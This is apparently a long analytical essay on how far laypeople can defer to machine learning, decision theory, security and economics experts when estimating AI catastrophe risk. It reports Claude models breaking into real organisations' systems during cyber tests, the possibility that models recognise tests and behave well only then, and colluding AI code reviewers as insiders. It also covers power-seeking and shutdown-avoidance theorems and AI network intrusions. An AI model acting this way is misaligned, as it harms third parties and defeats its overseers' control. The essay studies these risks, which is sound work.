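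Soares grants that these items are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to manage one of them is more likely to manage the others. Giving each a middling probability and multiplying would therefore make survival look less likely than it is. He is pessimistic because he judges that humanity isn't competent enough, and he cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. He says that his confidence would collapse if humanity were about to become much more competent about AI than it appears to be about everything else. Most of his answer therefore depends on one broad judgement about institutions, which no discipline on the reply's list studies.

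A commenter called titotal pointed out that the post relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Carlsmith gave the closest equivalent of this premise a probability of only 40%, yet the post's list omits it.

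Soares also makes an observation that favours deferring by parts. He says that technical people know how bad things are on the technical side but imagine that policy people have their side under control, and policy people make the same mistake about the technical side. If he is right, specialists are too hopeful about the parts they know least, and asking each group only about its own part would avoid that error.

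### The charge against long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, thinks arguments built like Carlsmith's commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of roughly 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

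Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to properly condition the later probabilities on the earlier stages having happened, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary. And they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so anyone can make any event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

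The last error could easily matter for Carlsmith's total. Raising each of his first five numbers by ten percentage points, a change that few people could defend or refute, increases the product from 5% to 12%. The first error is worse when different fields supply the numbers. A political scientist estimating premise 5 has to assume premise 4, that AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite every precaution. In that world, governments and companies have probably turned out to be less capable than the political scientist now believes. An estimate of premise 5 based on today's opinion of governments will therefore be too low, and the mistake won't be visible in the arithmetic.

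There are good reasons not to call the method a fallacy, though. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and Silver's stages are one example, chosen after the surprise. Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his numbers were conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time. That is only an anecdote, but forecasters in the tournament found out whether their forecasts were right.

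Carlsmith discussed all three worries in his own report. He accepted that it is difficult to imagine the earlier premises being true and that the number of premises might affect the result. But he replied that a short argument can also mislead, because it hides how many separate things have to be true, and some outcomes do have many requirements. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also tried versions about avoiding catastrophe and got much the same result. If the number of premises had been lowering his answer, the short version should have produced a higher one. The check is weak, however, because he knew the earlier answer and admitted that he had become used to thinking in six steps. A better test is to have other people supply the numbers, as forecasters later did.

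Carlsmith agreed that catastrophe could come by other routes. AI systems might seek power without having all three APS properties, or somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His total is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power, and he would add a percentage point or two to cover these other routes. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. He defended his list of premises by saying that it captured his main uncertainties and that he would worry far less if he learned that one of the premises was false.

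### Missing branches

Whether a percentage point or two is enough depends on how well people judge what a list omits. Psychologists have tested this with fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees*, a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1978, used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with three of the main branches removed from the tree.

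The second group should have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems". For instance, if the first group had assigned 40 cases to the three branches, that category should have grown by 40. It grew by only about half as much as it should have. The mechanics overlooked a good part of what wasn't on the page, even though they had spent their careers on cars that wouldn't start, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

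Later experiments found the same effect, which psychologists call pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* compared three explanations and attributed the effect mostly to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Ambiguous categories increased the bias. Both problems apply to AI catastrophe, since nobody has seen one and terms such as "superficially attractive to deploy" are ambiguous.

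We can't tell from the mechanics' estimates which group was right, because the experiment compared two lists with each other and not with a record of actual breakdowns. The longer list may have made people think of too many rare faults. The experiment does show that the wording of a list changes the answers of people who know the subject well. The direction of the error also depends on what is on the list. Adding to a list of ways things can go wrong makes failure seem more likely, while adding to a list of conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe makes the catastrophe seem less likely.

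Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add "other survival stories" as an extra layer to cover everything else, but Grossi shows how little this helps. If the extra layer has a 50% chance of working, the 6.25% figure falls to 3.1%. If the layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each with its own 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.4% instead. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, any number for the extra layer is arbitrary, and so is the total.

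### Who should choose the list

The fault-tree experiments suggest that real experts can reach different answers depending on how they split the question. The choice of split also affects which fields assess the parts. If an expert's probabilities were perfectly consistent, every complete split would give the same answer, because the multiplication rule holds for any sequence of premises. A defender of the reply could argue on that basis that the choice is a matter of convenience and needs no special expertise.

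Engineers and forecasters do have relevant experience. Engineers build fault trees for complicated machines and can compare them with records of past breakdowns. Forecasters can learn from their scores which ways of splitting a question work. Neither advantage carries over fully to an event that has never happened and might be decades away. Philosophers wrote two of the lists above and are trained to spot missing premises, but Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. That seems likely to affect which items seem worth listing.

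In Lewis's version of the reply, people draw the web of considerations for themselves, without an expert. This is a real concession to independent judgment, because the web determines which experts they consult and what they ask them. It also lets people choose the parts that suit them, as Lewis feared. Yudkowsky notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. On the other side, Cappelen and colleagues see it as an advantage that their own list puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive.

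Splitting the AI risk question into parts doesn't require a single expert on decomposition if several fields help. A list of premises is public, and a specialist can point out that something is missing without being able to judge the whole list. Since people who know a subject are less prone to overlook a missing branch, it makes sense to show each field the full list before asking for any probabilities, so that economists can add the economic omissions and security researchers the technical ones. People could also work through two or three different lists and treat disagreement between the overall probabilities as a sign of a possible mistake. These precautions would catch many mistakes, but they offer less protection when an omitted branch lies outside every field consulted.

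## What machine learning, decision theory and computer security can answer

Most of the technical parts of the AI risk question belong to machine learning, decision theory and computer security. Machine learning researchers build AI systems, so they are best placed to judge when AI will match human experts and whether training gives it the goals its developers intend. Decision theorists study which choices best serve a given set of goals, so they can address whether capable agents would tend to seek power. Computer security specialists study whether defences keep attackers out. In Carlsmith's list, these questions make up premise 1, much of premise 3 and part of premise 5.

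### When AI will match human experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

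Grace and colleagues randomly assigned survey respondents to forecast either when machines could do every task or when they could do every occupation. These questions are nearly the same. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and reached 50% for every occupation only in 2116. Because the wordings were assigned at random, the 69-year gap almost certainly came from the questions and not from who answered them. The dates also changed between surveys, as a similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

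A layperson who deferred to machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 would have expected full automation in the middle of this century or early in the next, depending on the wording of the question. This fits Karnofsky's objection that building a technology is different from forecasting it. The answers about catastrophe were also inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause it.

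The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer poll. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and puts the same questions to superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI. It defined this as AI on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

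The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so their unconditional probability of AGI by then is 80% of 25%, or 20%. That probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, if it rises steadily between the published dates.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects everything to happen much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development down much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks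 before 2028.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues put roughly even odds on AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel put about 20% on an easier milestone, AI beating 90th-percentile professionals at most of their work, by 2039. The panel's milestone also requires a commercial product at a limited price and the agreement of most panellists, but those conditions might add a few years rather than decades.

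The panel also answered six months earlier, and its forecasts may already have been out of date. It forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had reached the level the panel expected for the end of the year more than seven months early. An error on one measure doesn't refute a forecast about 2050, but few other checks exist, and this one counts against the slower forecast.

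The faster forecast also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on one source. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extrapolated several recent trends, and their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

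Less than three months before, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They had already conceded that an older method, which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what length would show that AI could replace human programmers. In November they looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion. It is reasonable to change a forecast quickly after a surprise like this, but because their model was so inaccurate, they could be wrong again in either direction.

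Outsiders can't check most of the evidence about the current pace of AI progress. METR discloses in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This lack of access makes it harder to defer to machine learning as a field. On Ballantyne's definition, an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence, and only a few companies and the reviewers they let in have the best evidence on this question. A professor of machine learning without that access may be less of an expert on it than a company's own staff, who have a financial interest in the answer.

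The forecasts also change direction often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks the dates that public forecasters have given, which moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. The latest shift includes AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A person who deferred to these forecasters throughout would have reversed course twice in about three years. Informed opinion now ranges from next year to the second half of the century, even though people have clearly studied the question.

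### Whether training produces the intended goals

Developers train a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. They can see how it behaves, but nobody can yet reliably read its goals from its internal workings. A model that behaves well in training might have the goal its developers wanted, or one of many others that lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change.

AI companies now publish long arguments about the risks from particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, which means goals or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Such misalignment would be serious, affect a model's behaviour generally and have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training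 processes designed to produce bad results, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them afterwards. It judges that each line alone makes this kind of misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four moderate reasons add up to a strong one depends on whether they could all fail together. Suppose each line of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If they had a common cause, all four could miss it 30% of the time. One possible common cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If the current models behaved well only when they recognised a test, their results would be misleading, and so would the record of earlier models if they did the same.

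Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

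So the best outside assessment of whether current AI is safe depends on the answer to the timing question. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it stays low only while that remains true, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same report's section on AI that automates AI research, reached a similar result. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

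Accidents provide some evidence about models' goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

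The company's explanations of such incidents have varied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, told Congress that the configuration error explained the hacking better than misaligned goals did. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

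The models were doing the kind of task the testers had set, against targets they had been told were simulated, so the incidents aren't evidence of a hidden plan to gain power. But the incidents do show that training had failed to produce some of the restraint the company wanted. Carlsmith's third premise also involves a failure of training, but a much larger one.

Machine learning researchers can describe how existing models behave in situations that someone has tested or recorded. Carlsmith's premise is about how hard it would be to build safe versus unsafe versions of more capable systems that don't exist yet. To apply their findings to that premise, researchers have to assume the findings will still hold for larger models. Anthropic also notes this limitation, since the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experiments on today's models can make such a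 change seem more or less likely, but they can't rule it out.

### Whether most goals lead to seeking power

If nobody can say what goals future AI will have, it matters whether very different goals would lead to the same behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that they would, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

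In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork in a path. The left branch leads to a single outcome, A. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and we draw the reward for each outcome at random from the same range. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so a perfectly rational agent goes right with a probability of 75%, even though no one designed it to prefer having more options.

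Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the reward an ideal agent could expect from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2, which is the average value of A. The right branch has a power of 3/4, because the best of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. With *n* outcomes to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1). In this sense, an agent that goes right moves to the more powerful position.

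Suppose an agent that avoids shutdown can reach any of 99 other outcomes. Shutdown is the best of the 100 outcomes for only 1% of random goals, so the agent avoids it for the other 99%.

The result doesn't require independent random draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on the right branch in the other 18. By the general theorem, if one branch offers everything that another does and more, once the outcomes are relabelled, then most ways of reshuffling any given set of rewards favour the branch with more options.

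Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about how much it shows, partly over what counts as power. In the example, the agent goes right 75% of the time but picks each of B, C and D only 25% of the time. If D is the only outcome in which it takes control away from humans, a strong tendency to keep options open produces only a 25% chance of a takeover. Adding harmless outcomes to the right branch would lower that chance further.

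In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would lean towards if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He found no general leaning towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that these leanings give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since staying in operation or acquiring resources often does leave an agent with more choices. But often it doesn't, and then random desires give no reason to expect the agent to do either.

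David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises five challenges to Turner's theorem and others like it. Thorstad argues, in part, that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than the theorems supply. Power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Someone who finds the theorems worrying can reply that humans can switch AI off, so an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to weaken them. That seems right, but whether this reason would outweigh the losses and dangers of a conflict depends on how strong each side is, which isn't a question for decision theory.

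The same kind of mathematics can also help designers. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. The more patient they are, the more they will give up. This result is discouraging, but its conditions show designers what they could change.

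One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this condition and giving the agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. An agent that makes widgets, for example, would rather make 15 than 10 before a shutdown on Tuesday, but it would have no preference between making 10 before a Tuesday shutdown and 15 before a Friday one. Using up widgets to delay the shutdown would leave it with fewer whichever day the shutdown came, so it has a reason not to try. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in this way in small grid worlds, and the agents learned to do well for each running time while choosing at random between running times. These agents are far simpler than a system that can plan a research programme,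 but the result shows that competent agents don't necessarily seek to stay switched on.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

All of this concerns agents that choose perfectly according to fixed rewards or preferences. Real AI systems make mistakes, and it isn't obvious that they have any single goal in the required sense, so Turner's 2021 theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also counts goals as if they were drawn or shuffled at random, while developers train AI towards particular goals. If training made 90% of agents value shutdown on request above everything else, those agents would accept shutdown however many other outcomes they could reach.

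Later papers have brought the theory closer to trained systems. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced perfect choice with a much weaker condition. Roughly, a decision procedure must have some setting that can be changed to point it at different outcomes, and more of the possible settings must point it at the larger set of outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, took training into account by assuming that the agent ends up with one of the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown if it meets a new situation in which it can.

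Much depends on how an agent is assumed to get its goal. Many goals may fit the training data, but a training method could favour simple ones, or ones close to human concepts that the model has already learned, and these might not lead to seeking power at all. Decision theorists can't say which goals the method favours. This is the earlier question about intended goals, which machine learning researchers haven't answered for future systems either. Decision theorists can therefore conclude only that if future AI plans well and has goals spread widely over the possibilities, it will usually prefer to keep its options open.

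### Whether defences would hold

An AI system that sought power would probably have to get past computer defences, either to escape its developer's control or to take over other systems. Computer security specialists have recently gathered evidence on whether AI systems can do this, and it is much more direct than the evidence about their goals. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute thought the attack's 32 steps would take human professionals about 20 hours.

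By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, and that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the newer model's median cost at $168 per successful attack. The institute's staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a specialist security firm, and its chief executive said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Their surprise suggests that even people who work on this full time have trouble predicting the next few months.

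The conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the models extra access. The lack of defenders matters most. In its April evaluation, the institute said it couldn't be sure how models would do against well-defended systems, because its tests didn't penalise them for actions that would set off alarms.

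In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model scored only 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

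That finding is probably compatible with the institute's result, in which the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 of its completed runs. The institute's network followed many of the best practices for keeping attackers out, but nobody was monitoring it for intruders. A model that is excellent at breaking in and mediocre at hiding would do very well there and worse on a monitored network. Security specialists therefore agree that AI attackers have improved quickly, but they have much less evidence on whether an alert defender could stop them.

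### What changes when the attacker is an AI

Some computer security knowledge applies to any attacker. A software update that fixes a vulnerability stops both people and AI systems from exploiting it, and a computer with no network connection is hard for either to reach. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. But much of what security specialists know is about how human attackers behave, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to AI.

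Computer security can help answer how AI changes the cost of an attack. Defences usually work by making a break-in take more skilled labour than the target is worth, rather than by making it impossible, and skilled attackers are scarce. A small hospital may be safe from an expert who would need two weeks to break in, but not from software that can do it overnight for less than $200 while attacking a thousand other hospitals.

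Specialists also predict attacks from motives. Criminals want money, spies want secrets, and most of both want to avoid prison. The models in Anthropic's four incidents had none of these motives. They broke into real organisations because they were working on an exercise, so asking who stood to gain would not have identified them as likely attackers. An AI system that sought power for its own purposes would be different again, and there is no record of past cases from which to learn its habits. Its methods could also be unfamiliar. According to Constantin, the OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools while attacking the hardened network, which the institute had not seen in its simulated networks before.

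The greatest difference may be that the attacker starts inside. Security teams mostly try to keep outsiders out, but an AI system that turned against its developer would already have permission to read and write the company's code. The field has methods for dealing with disloyal employees, such as limiting what each person can access and requiring a second person to approve important changes. These methods work partly because anyone invited to join a conspiracy might report it. But if one copy of a model writes the code and another copy reviews it, both could have the same unintended goal from the start, so neither would need to recruit the other.

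Even if security specialists could predict exactly which networks would be compromised, they would have assessed only part of Carlsmith's fifth premise. Almost all the field's experience is of attacks that victims recover from by disconnecting the affected machines, restoring data from backups and changing passwords, usually with help from companies that the attacker never reached. Permanent loss of control would require an attack from which nobody could recover in this way, and a simulation of one company's network can't test whether that is possible. Recovery might fail, for example, if the people attempting it depended on AI systems for the work.

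## What economics and the history of technology can answer

Economists and historians of technology study who pays for a new machine, how much it adds to output, and how long people take to reorganise their work around it. Their evidence bears on Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy powerful AI. It also bears on how soon people might depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover from losing control of it.

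### Growth when machines do everything

In a standard growth model, output depends on workers, machines and ideas. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers raises output by less and less. A farmer, for example, can drive only one tractor at a time. Lasting growth therefore has to come from new ideas, and people have to think of them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years. The paper divides production into tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and machines do it from then on.

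If machines do every task, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce. Suppose $100 of machinery produces $30 of goods a year, people invest 20% of what they produce, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. Investment adds $6 of machinery and wear removes $5, so the stock of machinery grows by 1% a year. If better technology also raises each machine's output by 2% a year, the economy grows by 3%. After 35 years of such improvements, $100 of machinery produces $60 a year, investment adds $12, and the economy grows by 9%. After another 35 years it grows by 21%. The growth rate rises without limit, although it is finite at any given date.

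The acceleration is stronger if machines also do all the research. More output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. In a simplified version of the equation that Aghion and colleagues use, the growth rate of technology is *A*^φ, where *A* is the level of technology and φ is a positive number. If φ is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes 10 and the third takes 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Output can't really become infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until it met some limit the model leaves out, such as a shortage of energy.

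### The tasks that machines can't do

Whether growth can explode before machines can do every task depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When this elasticity is below one, tasks are poor substitutes. For example, more typing does little for a hospital that has no surgeon.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has ten equally important tasks and that output is 10 divided by the sum of 1/*x* over all ten, where *x* is the amount of each task done. This formula has an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. Every *x* starts at 1, so output starts at 1.

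| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| Machines do 1,000 times as much of one task | 1.1 |
| Machines do 1,000 times as much of nine tasks | 9.9 |
| Machines do 1,000,000 times as much of nine tasks | Just under 10 |
| Machines do 1,000 times as much of nine tasks, and all the workers move to the tenth | 92 |
| Machines do 1,000 times as much of all ten tasks | 1,000 |

Once machines do nine of the tasks, making them another thousand times more productive adds less than 1% to output, because the tenth task is a bottleneck, or "weak link". Moving all the workers to that task helps a great deal, but can be done only once. Automating it removes the bottleneck and raises output from 92 to 1,000.

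The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in 1967. Sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. That could explain why growth has stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation.

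If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires machines to do every task. If it is exactly one, automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough, under some assumptions about how ideas build on each other.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. In their model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. The results are preliminary, and the measurement behind them is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic.

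Critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) notes that growth in the simulation reaches 13% by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the wider divide between the two groups largely to economists' view that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. A growth model can show how much depends on the last few tasks, but economists have no special knowledge of when machines will be able to do them and must rely on machine learning researchers, whose forecasts differ by decades.

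### Davidson's conclusion and the economists' forecasts

Davidson concluded in 2021, as quoted by Karnofsky, that economic considerations "don't provide a good reason to dismiss the possibility" of transformative AI this century. This conclusion is more modest than a forecast of explosive growth, and easier to defend. Davidson added that, from one plausible economic perspective, sufficiently advanced AI would be expected to cause explosive growth.

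Later work by economists is mostly consistent with that conclusion. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, but calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed it up. He expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on the same essay for its much more cautious headline, but the two positions are compatible.

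Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth conflict less than they appear to. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on the adoption he considered realistic in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, but they assumed AI that can broadly replace human labour, so an economist could accept both figures.

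To compare economists with other groups directly, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Many of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of American economic growth, first with nothing assumed and then on the assumption of "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at least as cheaply and reliably. The economists gave it a 14% chance on average. The medians for annual growth were:

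| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

None of these figures is close to the 30% that Davidson considered. Even a pessimist about bottlenecks might find the economists' 3.5% surprisingly low, because AI that surpassed people at most tasks in 2030 would have at least 15 more years to take over the rest, and Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation produces several times as much growth. The economists mainly cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, along with ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were also unsure of their forecasts. For the late 2040s with rapid progress, the median economist's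 range ran from 1% to 7%, meant to leave a 10% chance of growth below it and a 10% chance of growth above it.

The sample has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and just two of the 69 economists were from the especially well-known group. Still, the survey provides the kind of evidence needed for deferring by parts, because Karger and colleagues told the economists what to assume about AI and asked them only about the economic effects.

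The economists still disagreed once they had that assumption. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how quickly AI would improve. This suggests that economists would still disagree even if machine learning researchers could tell them what AI will be able to do. But the finding may overstate the problem, because the scenarios are so broad that two people who both assume rapid progress can picture quite different machines in 2050.

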